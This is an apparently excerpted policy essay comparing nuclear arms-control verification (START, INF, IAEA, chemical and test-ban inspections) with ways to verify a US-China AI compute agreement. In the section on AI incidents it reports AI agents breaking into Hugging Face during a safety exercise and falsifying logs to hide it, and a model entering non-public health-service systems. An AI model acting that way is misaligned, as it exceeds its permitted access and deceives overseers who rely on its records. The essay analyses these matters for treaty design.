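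The inventory is the closest to a START declaration, and electricity use is a good way to check it. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, or very roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of servers, networking and cooling, so a site with 20,000 of them needs about 28 megawatts. If a government declares 20,000 H100s at a site but satellite images show substations and cooling for 140 megawatts, it would need to explain the difference. The explanation may be innocent, since operators often build for chips they have not bought yet, but the other side would know which site to investigate.

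Sales records provide another check. The United States could compare the Nvidia chips China declares with Nvidia's delivery records, but it has no such records for chips that Chinese firms design and make at home. Those chips will matter more as China replaces American products.

A bigger problem is that an honest Chinese inventory could expose Chinese companies to American penalties. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that US investigators were looking into suspected chip smuggling in November 2026. Beijing would have to either list any smuggled chips by serial number, which would give Washington evidence, or omit them and make its first declaration false. START negotiators did not have this problem, because neither superpower had illegally bought its missiles from the other. Keeping export controls out of the talks helped to get them started, but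 an inventory would bring the subject back. The parties might have to agree that nobody could use a declaration to enforce export law, and it would be hard to persuade Congress to accept that.

The location of computing hardware is also a weaker guide to who controls it than location was for missiles. New START prohibited each side from basing its strategic weapons abroad, so the owner and country of every item were obvious. By contrast, a Chinese company can rent American chips in a Malaysian data centre. Declarations under the draft would therefore list main tenants as well as operators. For the same reason, an agreement between two countries would need either the cooperation of several others or a requirement that each party declare the computing its companies rent abroad.

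The main protection against false declarations of chip transfers is that two parties report each shipment. If the sender reports 5,000 chips and the recipient reports 4,000, the discrepancy is visible without a warehouse inspection. The IAEA matches reports of nuclear material transfers in the same way. Matching is less useful if the buyer and seller collude, or if the transfer is within one country, because only one government reports it.

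Companies' statements to investors can fill part of the gap. On a 17 November call, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping licensed products to China from its Hopper line, which includes the H200 (Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*). If either government reported a large licensed delivery of H200s the following week, the other could ask why Nvidia had told investors something different.

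The chips could also help show where they are. A server at a known location sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A late reply does not prove that the chip is farther away, because a slow network can also cause one. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from another machine.

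### The European notice and its limits

Of the four duties, notice of a large training run has the clearest counterpart in existing law. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate their chips well in advance, so the notice can fall due before training ends. If a developer fails to report a model, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the developer.

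Reporting to European regulators provides useful experience with forms, definitions and deadlines. It is weaker evidence that rival states could report to each other, because companies that want to sell in Europe answer to a regulator with legal power over them. The United States and China have no such power over each other's laboratories.

A rival can check whether the figures in a notification are consistent. If a party declares a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run on 20,000 H100s lasting 60 days, it has 1.2 million chip-days available. At a realistic 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per chip per day, that comes to only 4.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the party has more chips than it says, plans to run them for longer, or has declared the wrong amount of compute. The same calculation can show whether a government's declared chip inventory is large enough to perform the run it reports.

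Notice of a training run is the weakest of the four notices because failure to report a run is much harder to catch. Satellite images would not show whether a busy data centre was training a model or answering customers. Employees might reveal the run. The developer might also release a model that looks too capable for the training its government declared, but by then the run would be over, and better algorithms would be a plausible excuse.

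Thirty days' notice also puts a developer at a commercial disadvantage, because rivals learn roughly when its next model is coming and how much it is spending on it. Restrictions on publication, like those in START I's annex, would keep the notice from other companies but not from the rival government. The parties could reveal less by giving broad ranges for compute and dates, but this would make contradictions harder to spot.

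### When an AI system reaches a foreign network

Incidents that might warrant a notice have already occurred. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. In a separate case, OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to send a notice.

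A country notified of an intrusion often has its own evidence, because the intrusion happened on its side of the border. If Beijing reports that an AI agent accessed one server and American investigators find traces on forty, the notice is wrong. The basic facts of an incident are therefore easier to check than a training run.

A country that is told an attack was an accident may have no way to tell whether it was. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, warns in The Straits Times that an attacked government might struggle to distinguish a malfunction from an ordered attack. A state could also attack deliberately and then report a malfunction. A third or fourth "accident" against useful targets would be hard to believe, but the state might need to do this only once.

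The sender may also be mistaken. According to VOA, the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A government relying on such logs could send a false notice in good faith. START had no procedure for records falsified by the monitored system itself, a problem missiles do not pose. An incident notice should therefore list what the sender has not yet confirmed, and the sender should have to correct the notice as the investigation continues.

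Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their governments, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, suggests a threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as the shutdown of a hospital. Triolo's example of an agent entering a website implies a lower threshold, which would produce many more notifications. The lower threshold seems better for making notification routine, provided that minor cases go to technical staff rather than ministers.

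A voluntary accord between the White House and leading companies may provide part of what the United States would need to notify China of AI incidents. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By then, they are also due to announce controls meant to keep models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways. Such controls could detect an incident, but they do not create a legal duty to report it to Washington in time to warn Beijing.

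### How much notification can do

Notification is probably the easiest part of nuclear verification to adapt to AI. It needs no foreign inspectors in a data centre, and a government can start with information it could require from its own companies. The parties can also begin with one type of message and add others later, much as the risk reduction centres did.

The United States and China have started with incident alerts, which do little to verify a limit. War on the Rocks notes that their September agreement contains no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. If the alert channel works, it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, which would be enough to justify it. But Washington would not learn from it how many chips China has, and a chip inventory would come closer to arms control.

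Like the older IAEA safeguards, notifications also fail to reveal hidden sites, because a hidden site generates no messages to compare. Even at declared sites, much of the deterrent to cheating under START came from the chance that inspectors would arrive and count for themselves. An AI inventory without inspections would still be useful for sites large enough to check from outside. But the other side would mostly have to trust its rival's word on how many chips a building held or what they had been used for the previous month.

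## Inspection quotas and resident inspectors

American and Russian treaties gave each side a quota of inspections per year and let it choose which of the other's missile bases to visit without giving a reason. Without a quota, a government that wants to inspect a rival's base has to say that it suspects something, which may provoke the rival, or embarrass the government if it is wrong. A quota lets it inspect without making an accusation. It also limits how many visits the host must accept in a year, which mattered to militaries that expected inspectors to look for more than missiles.

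The INF Treaty allowed fewer inspections over time. In the first 90 days, each side could inspect every listed missile base and support facility, except factories, to check the opening declarations (Reagan Library, 1987). Each side could then make 20 inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The quota could shrink because both sides were eliminating their missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991 (Harahan, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, 2019). After that, inspectors mostly had to confirm that the old bases stayed empty.

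New START allowed 18 inspections a year: ten "Type One" visits to bases with deployed missiles and bombers, and eight "Type Two" visits to places with non-deployed ones. START I had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that a Type One visit both checked the declared data and counted the warheads on a missile, which used to require separate inspections. If each Type One visit counts as two, New START's total is also 28.

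The number of sites to inspect also fell, from 70 in four former Soviet republics under START I to 35 in Russia under New START, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The rate of actual visits rose from 0.40 to 0.51 per site per year. The center quotes Admiral Mike Mullen, then the most senior US officer, as saying that there were almost twice as many inspections per facility under New START, but that is true only with the double counting.

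### From notice to report

A Type One inspection of a Russian missile base began with a message sent through the risk reduction centres a little more than a day before the American team landed. The message did not name the base. The team's leader named it only after the team had arrived at an agreed airport. The Russians then had to stop moving missiles out of the base and take the inspectors there.

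At the base, the hosts told the inspectors how many missiles it had and how many warheads each carried. The inspectors picked one missile. The hosts opened its nose, with a cover over the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the objects underneath. They could also read the identifiers on missiles in storage and compare them with the database. At the end, both sides signed a report, which recorded any disagreement for a joint commission to take up later.

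Inspectors checked the warheads on one missile per visit. At a base with 40 missiles, a visit would have had a 1 in 40 chance of catching Russia if it had put extra warheads on a single missile, and a 1 in 2 chance if it had overloaded 20. The inspections were therefore good at catching cheating large enough to matter in a war but poor at catching a single overloaded missile, which was a reasonable priority for a treaty that allowed each side 1,550 warheads.

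### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators cannot determine the right quota from the technology alone. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviets offered three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that neither figure came from a technical expert and that each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept.

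The change in the figures supports him. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the American figure was 20 and the Soviet figure three in August 1960. In a letter published by the American Presidency Project, Kennedy told Khrushchev that the United States had reduced its figure from 12–20 to 8–10, and that he had hoped Moscow would make a similar move. By February 1963 the American figure was seven. Better seismology may explain some of the earlier fall, but the science had hardly changed in the few weeks between Kennedy's letter and the request for seven. A Western message to Khrushchev, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, presented the whole reduction as a concession and said that the remaining gap "should not be impossible to resolve".

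A misunderstanding had made the dispute over the number of inspections harder to resolve. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of its official history, describes informal talks in late 1962 between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, with no interpreter present. Dean said afterwards that he had mentioned eight to ten inspections. The Soviets understood two to four, and in December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept the "offer". Kennedy replied that there had been no such offer, but Soviet negotiators kept referring to it.

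It seems doubtful that five inspections would have produced a complete test ban. Khrushchev had often said that more than three would amount to spying, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought it useless to haggle over the number because the Soviets had repeatedly said they would accept none. When the final talks opened in July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three he had offered. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where nobody needed inspectors, and left underground testing legal.

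The Soviets were interested in automatic seismic stations on their territory, and American and Soviet scientists endorsed the idea in September 1962. But Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told him that the stations could not replace inspections because too little was known about Soviet earthquakes. Supporters of an AI agreement who hope to replace visits with meters and sensors at data centres would first need to know what readings those instruments give during normal operation.

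### The odds of catching a training run

Although the number is a political choice, negotiators can calculate what it would buy. Suppose that a country declares 60 data centres, that inspectors visit 12 different ones a year at random, and that they always recognise a breach when they reach the right building. If one site is in breach all year, the chance of a visit is 12 in 60, or 20%. If three are, the inspectors miss all of them only when all three are among the 48 sites they do not visit:

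chance of finding at least one = 1 − (48 × 47 × 46) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 49%

If the breach is a three-month training run and the 12 annual inspections are evenly spaced, only three of them fall within it.

| Breach | One site | Three sites at once |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts all year | 20% | 49% |
| Lasts three months | 5% | 14% |

Repeated inspections are more likely to reach the site of a permanent violation than to coincide with a temporary one. If inspectors choose 12 sites afresh each year, they have a 67% chance of visiting a forbidden missile silo within five years. If a developer does one forbidden three-month run a year at one site, inspectors have only a 23% chance of visiting during any of those runs over the same period.

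Real inspectors could improve on random selection by using satellite images or a surge in power use to identify the right site. But they might reach it and fail to recognise what the chips were doing. A quota for declared sites also gives them no chance of finding a training run at an undeclared site.

More inspections would help. To have an even chance of visiting a given site during a three-month run, inspectors would need to make 30 visits in that time, or 120 a year, which is two per site. Nuclear inspectors have worked at rates closer to this. New START's 18 annual visits for 35 sites gave about a 51% chance of reaching any particular site, if inspectors never repeated a site. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the IAEA's workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or more than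 two per facility, although one visit may cover several activities.

Cost is probably a smaller obstacle to inspections than secrecy. Baker roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspecting data centres under his chip-based scheme, including interruptions to their work, would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. But 120 visits would expose ten times as much as 12 to inspectors whom the host regards as spies.

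A quota also lets a cheat plan around inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of START I describes a combined quota of 15 data-update and suspect-site inspections a year, with no more than two at any one facility. After the second visit, a facility was exempt from these inspections until the next year. A missile force could gain little from knowing this, but an AI developer could start a three-month training run the day after the inspectors left.

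The same problem arises when inspectors use up their visits early. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, a State Department tally, shows that by October the United States had used 14 of its 18 inspections and Russia had used 12. The treaty year began in February, so the United States had four inspections left for about four months. Data centre inspectors would also have to keep some visits in reserve, or carry over part of the quota, so that the host could never be sure the year's visits were over.

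### Records of what the chips did

A missile silo is still there when inspectors arrive, but a training run may be over, with the same chips back to answering customers' questions. Quotas can therefore work for AI only if inspectors can check what a data centre did earlier, using records that the operator cannot secretly rewrite. Daley proposes that national law should require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep such records, and that a technical body run jointly by both countries should compare them with the chip inventory.

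Chaining a log's entries is an established way to make tampering detectable. A program calculates a short code from each entry together with the code of the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every code that follows. Each day the operator sends the latest code to the other government. The code reveals practically nothing about the log's contents, but an inspector who later reads the log can recalculate the codes and check that they match the ones sent.

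This protects an entry from later changes, but an operator could still record a training run as customer service from the start. Inspectors would have to check that claim against power use, network traffic or counters in the chips.

If the records are honest and go back a year, any of the next 12 inspections could reveal a finished run, and the chance for one site returns to 20%. If the records go back five years and the inspectors visit all 60 sites in that time, they will see the record of every run, after an average wait of about two and a half years. By then the developer has had the model for years and may have copied it many times. Daley warns that finding a run after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". He would add hardware reporting during training and a fast procedure for demanding an inspection.

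Old records could still deter a government that expected to be punished for a breach two years later. But they come too late for an agreement meant to prevent surprise, and the alternative is to have an inspector on site during the training run.

### Watching the factory gate

The INF Treaty let each side station inspectors at one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, could no longer make SS-20s, but it still assembled a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25. The first stages of the two missiles looked much the same from outside, so the Soviets could have shipped banned missiles as permitted ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty Americans lived beside the plant for 13 years and watched every truck that left.

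The United States had no factory with the same problem, so the treaty gave the Soviets the same right to monitor the gates of a former missile production plant in Magna, Utah, around the clock. Soviet inspectors had much less to find there, but Moscow would have found it hard to accept foreign inspectors at a Soviet factory without having its own at an American one. The treaty's inspections ended on 31 May 2001, according to the US government's International Information Programs.

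Monitoring a factory gate works well for missiles because a missile stage is too large to leave in a car. The monitors could ignore small vehicles and check every departing vehicle large enough to carry a stage, whereas a quota would have limited them to a sample. They never had to see the assembly line. START I's inspection protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, included a section on continuous monitoring. New START dropped the permanent monitors at Votkinsk, and the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) describes New START's verification as less costly and complex than START's.

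The nearest AI equivalent is a chip factory. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that production is so concentrated that the United States and China could determine how many chips exist by auditing the major suppliers. This is plausible, but a guard at the gate could not do the counting, because a single van can carry several hundred AI chips. Monitors would have to count inside the plant, probably where workers package the finished chips. There they would learn about failure rates and customers, which manufacturers keep secret.

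Many of these factories are also outside the two countries. The INF Treaty dealt with a similar problem by allowing inspections in "basing countries", the allies that hosted the missiles, though no more than half of a year's quota could be used in any one of them. Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, is the most important host of factories making American-designed chips. China would be reluctant to sign anything that treated Taiwan's consent as that of a separate state, and Taiwan would be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors.

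Monitors at a data centre's gate would be easier to arrange, and they could support the inventory by checking chips going in and out. But they would learn almost nothing about training, because the operator can send a finished model out over a network.

### Auditors inside the laboratory

AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese auditors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and data centres. They could question employees, examine hardware, and read but not change the companies' code, internal messages, work logs and records of chip use. Most of this would need no new technology, since AI companies already log their experiments and much of what their staff do.

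Such access could verify rules that a chip count cannot. AI Frontiers' main example is a ban on AI systems that do AI research on their own. Auditors would check whether the jobs using the most computing power were for research into new capabilities. They could also inspect the data used to train a model further after its main training run, and allow work on safety or medicine but not on other skills.

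Resident auditors would also largely remove the timing problem, because they would be present for all three months of a run. The remaining ways to cheat would be using an undeclared site or keeping the work off the systems that auditors can read. AI Frontiers suggests that auditors could direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search the records for violations. Outside agents would be better, because the company could have altered its own.

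The obvious objection to inspections is that they would expose company secrets. AI Frontiers accepts that companies would become transparent to auditors from a competing nation but thinks this would change little, because staff move between companies and publish their research, and foreign intelligence services can bribe employees or break into networks. This is a weak argument for granting access, because stealing secrets is slow, risky and incomplete, and a government can try to make it harder. AI Frontiers also points out that Russian and American inspectors counted warheads in each other's bases. But they counted covered objects on one missile at a time, and the monitors at Votkinsk stood outside the factory. None of them were allowed to read the missile's blueprints, which would have been closer to giving an auditor access to a company's code.

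The country in the lead would also give up more than its rival. Daley makes this point even about an agreement just to declare large training runs. If a lead in AI could become decisive and lasting, the country behind might welcome monitoring, but the leader might have no reason to agree to it. Whole-lab inspection makes this worse because the auditors could take home the methods that produced the lead. Such inspection seems realistic only if both governments are more afraid of what AI might do than of each other. According to AI Frontiers, a crisis could bring this about.

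American companies have promised a more limited kind of resident auditor. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These promises are voluntary, and a company can withdraw one more easily than a state can leave a treaty. The monitors at Votkinsk were also useful to Washington because they worked for the US government, whereas Beijing would have little reason to trust an evaluator whom an American company had invited in.

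The evaluators could still help prepare for an agreement, because companies would learn which records an outsider needs and how much the arrangement disrupts their work. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, where more was at stake.

### Who would do the work

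Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used the staff of an international organisation 5% of the time. Multilateral treaties used such staff about 47% of the time. An agreement between only the United States and China would probably follow the bilateral pattern, with each country sending its own inspectors.

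The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, a few months before the INF Treaty came into force. A Navy captain led the American team that signed off on the elimination of the last SS-20. Under the missile treaties, each side gave the other a list of its inspectors in advance, and the host could object to individuals. Military officers made good inspectors partly because, as Baker points out, most of the work was simple measurement.

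Part of an AI inspection would be just as simple. After fairly short training, a technician can read serial numbers and check them against power use. Recognising a disguised training run in a month of logs takes a different skill, and the people who have it mostly work for the companies they would be inspecting. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and say that senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

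Two superpowers could afford to close that gap. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, compared with about $600 million for 20,000 H100 chips at roughly $30,000 each. Closing it would be harder for an international organisation, where an AI specialist might earn ten times as much as a nuclear inspector of the same rank.

Keeping inspectors may be harder than hiring them. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. An AI inspector who left after seven years would know how several competing laboratories worked, and their rivals would want to hire her. Banning inspectors from working in the industry for some years after they leave would protect those secrets, but it would also deter many of the engineers the inspectorate needed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also estimate that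 AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, so even the inspectors who stayed would need regular retraining.

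## Inspections triggered by evidence of a breach

Inspection quotas cover only sites that a government has listed. If American analysts suspected that China was running an unlisted data centre, the United States would need a separate right to inspect it. Arms control treaties have granted this right in several forms, which differ mainly in who can start an inspection and who can stop it.

| Inspection | Where | Who can start it | Who can stop it |
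|---|---|---|---|
| START I suspect-site inspection | Factories on an agreed list | Either side, within a yearly quota | Nobody |
| START I special-access visit | Anywhere | Either side can propose one | The host, by not agreeing |
| IAEA special inspection | Places the agency has reason to think relevant | The agency | Nobody in law, though a host can refuse |
| Test-ban on-site inspection | Up to 1,000 square kilometres | Any party, if 30 of 51 council members approve | 22 council members who withhold their votes |
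| Chemical challenge inspection | Anywhere under a party's control | Any party | 31 of 41 council members |

START I gave inspectors little access to suspect sites beyond those on its list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* explains that suspect-site inspections checked whether plants capable of assembling mobile missiles were doing so secretly. A plant was added to the list if it began making missiles as large as a mobile intercontinental missile, or if it had made mobile missiles under permanent monitoring and then stopped. Each suspect-site inspection counted against the quota for routine data checks.

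To visit any other location, a government had to go through the treaty's joint commission. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, it could call a special session and propose a visit. The other side had seven days to reply. It could accept, suggest another way of settling the question, or postpone the meeting by up to ten days, but the protocol did not require it to allow the visit.

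Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, international inspectors would look for traces of an explosion, but only with 30 votes in favour. The treaty is not in force, so inspectors have only rehearsed. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) points out that governments have paid far less attention to the step before an inspection, in which the parties try to clear up a suspicious event among themselves.

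Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, an inspection of an accused state goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in that decision. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country.

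Under these rules, an evenly split council would block a nuclear-test inspection but let a chemical one proceed. A government that abstains to stay out of a quarrel between two powerful states is in effect voting against the nuclear-test inspection or for the chemical one. In an AI agreement with many members, most would be reluctant to offend the United States or China, so the chemical rule looks much better. An agreement between only those two countries would have no neutral members to vote, so START I is the closer model.

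### North Korea's refusal

North Korea refused the IAEA's best-known request for a special inspection. The country's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and the next month it declared its nuclear material, including a small amount of plutonium that it said it had separated from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. The agency's director general, Hans Blix, described what followed in a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993).

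Separating plutonium leaves waste, and the mix of isotopes in the plutonium and the waste should match. In the North Korean samples they did not match, which implied that the waste came from plutonium North Korea had not declared, and that inspectors had not seen the waste from the plutonium it had declared. This suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in several operations, though the analysis could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

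The agency therefore looked for the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no larger than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures, whose source Blix did not name, showed two likely waste stores. One was a building that agency officials had visited in September 1992, when their hosts told them it had a single storey. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, the store was being covered with earth and planted with trees.

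Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. When that failed, he formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that both sites were military. The agency's board looked at the pictures in closed session and called for access without a vote. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. By November, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), North Korea was also keeping inspectors out of sites they had visited routinely.

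The agency had shown that the declaration was unreliable, but it did not get the samples that might have settled how much plutonium was missing. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

For AI, the most useful part of this episode is the agency's decision to look for the waste rather than the plutonium. A finished model fits on a few hard drives, so it is at least as easy to hide as the plutonium. The power supply and cooling of the cluster that trained it are harder to hide, as the waste was. The timing is less encouraging, because the board took 51 days from the formal request to find North Korea in non-compliance, while 100,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days.

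### The inspection that nobody has requested

No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. In *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker (2002) counted none in the first five years, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. At least eight countries had held practice inspections.

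Later allegations were more serious. The United States, for example, accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, an American-led coalition bombed several Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions its choice of one target.

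Fear of retaliation probably explains much of the American restraint towards Iran. If the United States had requested an inspection, Iran could have responded by requesting one at almost any American chemical plant or military laboratory. Tucker lists this fear along with political considerations and the need to protect intelligence sources. The accuser has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal who supplied it.

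An accuser might also worry that inspectors would find nothing. They have 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. Tucker thought they were unlikely to find filled munitions, though they might find a telling pattern of discrepancies. A clean report would help the accused state and embarrass the accuser. The council would then review whether the accuser had abused its right to request an inspection, and could consider charging it part of the cost.

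There are also practical problems. At a workshop that Tucker organised, experts worked through a fictional inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex. The scenario called for 30 inspectors, whereas the real practice inspections had used teams of about ten. The two airlines flying there could each take only ten passengers per flight, and the inspectorate had no separate budget for the job.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a third explanation, that states do not invoke challenge inspections against a violator with a great-power patron. This fits Syria, which Russia protected with vetoes at the Security Council. But Russia could not have blocked an inspection unless 30 other members of the OPCW's Executive Council had voted with it. Its protection mattered later, when governments considered penalties, though an inspection may have seemed pointless if no penalty could follow. Patronage also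 does not easily explain why no state has requested an inspection of a country without powerful allies.

The risks of retaliation and of an embarrassing result therefore seem the better general explanations, though patrons matter in particular cases. Governments may also have settled some suspicions privately. The convention gives a state ten days to answer another's request for clarification, and a satisfactory answer may leave no public record.

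All of these reasons would apply between the United States and China. Both have data centres full of commercial and military secrets, so if one demanded an inspection, the other could retaliate within hours by naming a data centre to inspect in return, without needing a patron's help.

### How hidden sites come to light

A government needs to know where to look before it can accuse anyone of a breach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States and Russia got most of the information they needed to judge compliance from their own satellites and other sensors, and used inspections and data exchanges to help confirm it.

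People have exposed some of the largest secret programmes, though sometimes very late. In 1973 the Soviet Union began an illegal biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, which eventually employed more than 50,000 people. It became known only after one of its scientists defected to Britain in 1989 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

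A secret AI project would employ far fewer people than Biopreparat, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. But many of its employees would have worked at other companies, and foreign laboratories would be eager to hire them. An AI agreement could make it easier for them to come forward. Baker points out that the Additional Protocols, the IAEA's strongest agreements, give it wide authority to interview people in a country's nuclear programme. Interviews would be much less useful in a country where employees expected to be punished for speaking honestly.

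Purchases also leave evidence. Baker recounts how the IAEA examined Syria's orders of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding, while investigating a suspected secret reactor. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the suspect building was destroyed. This did not prove that Syria had built a reactor, but it gave investigators an explanation they could check against other records.

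With chips, accountants could go further and estimate how many are missing:

unexplained chips = chips produced − chips at declared sites − chips sold below the reporting size − chips scrapped

Even a small percentage error in chip accounting can leave many chips untracked. If factories produce 5 million advanced chips and the accounts are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 50,000 chips. That many H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 58 days. Accounting at plutonium plants has the same problem, which is why the IAEA also uses cameras and seals. Chip accounting could show that a large hidden cluster might exist, but not where it is.

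### How visibility falls with size

Electricity use could narrow the search. The table below uses the earlier figure of about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, which includes the chip's share of the power used by servers and cooling.

| H100-class chips | Power draw | Time to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | More than nine months |
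| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Nearly eight years |

A 140-megawatt data centre uses as much power as roughly 115,000 average American homes. It needs high-voltage lines, a large substation and a lot of cooling equipment, all of which satellites can photograph during construction. A 14-megawatt data centre uses about as much power as a large factory. Satellites can still see the building, but an analyst would have little reason to pick it out from thousands of others. At 1.4 megawatts, outside observation is close to useless without a tip.

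Smaller sites take longer to complete a forbidden run, which gives sources and analysts more time to notice them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if a militarily significant violation could be detected early enough to respond. An agreement could meet that standard today even with some hidden sites of 10,000 H100s, as long as a single site needed most of a year for a forbidden run.

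That margin would shrink as better algorithms reduced the number of chips a run needs. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a search based on power use would have to cover smaller sites and rule out many more unrelated buildings.

If the search succeeds and inspectors arrive with 12 hours' notice, the host would struggle to remove a cluster of 10,000 H100s without leaving signs of the move, especially under satellite surveillance. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so the cluster would weigh more than 160 tonnes. The host could, however, stop the training run and delete the records in minutes. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find particles from work that ended years earlier, but computation leaves no such residue. Inspectors could therefore establish that the host had an undeclared cluster, but perhaps not what the host had used it for. An agreement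 should make failure to declare a large cluster a breach in itself.

### Inspection without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want to remove the need for one government to accuse another. In work from the Uppsala research sprint, they propose creating a new international organisation rather than giving the job to the IAEA. Its industry participation would be modelled on the chemical weapons inspectorate, and its continuous monitoring on the test-ban network.

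The first layer would be a Global AI Monitoring Network. It would collect data on electricity grids and chip exports, patterns in the traffic between cloud computing services and their customers' software, and readings that operators sent voluntarily. The second would be on-site inspections, which could be routine visits to the largest facilities or responses to an anomaly in this data or a state's request. Finally, certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to make an accusation.

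In one dataset of arms control treaties, international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties themselves do. This supports making monitoring the first layer, but offers less support for triggering inspections automatically. A test-ban station can detect a suspicious tremor on its own, but a government must still request the inspection and win 30 votes in the treaty's Executive Council.

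The proposal deals well with some of the reasons that chemical inspections went unused. If a formula picks the site, no government has to reveal an intelligence source or explain itself when the inspectors find nothing, and retaliation is harder to justify. But the proposal omits two important figures, the alarm level and the expected rate of false alarms.

If the network checked 500 data centres once a month, and each check of a compliant site had a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, the 6,000 checks a year would produce about 60 false alarms. If one site then carried out a forbidden three-month training run, and each monthly check had a 75% chance of detecting it, the run would add two or three real alarms, so about 96% of the year's alarms would be false.

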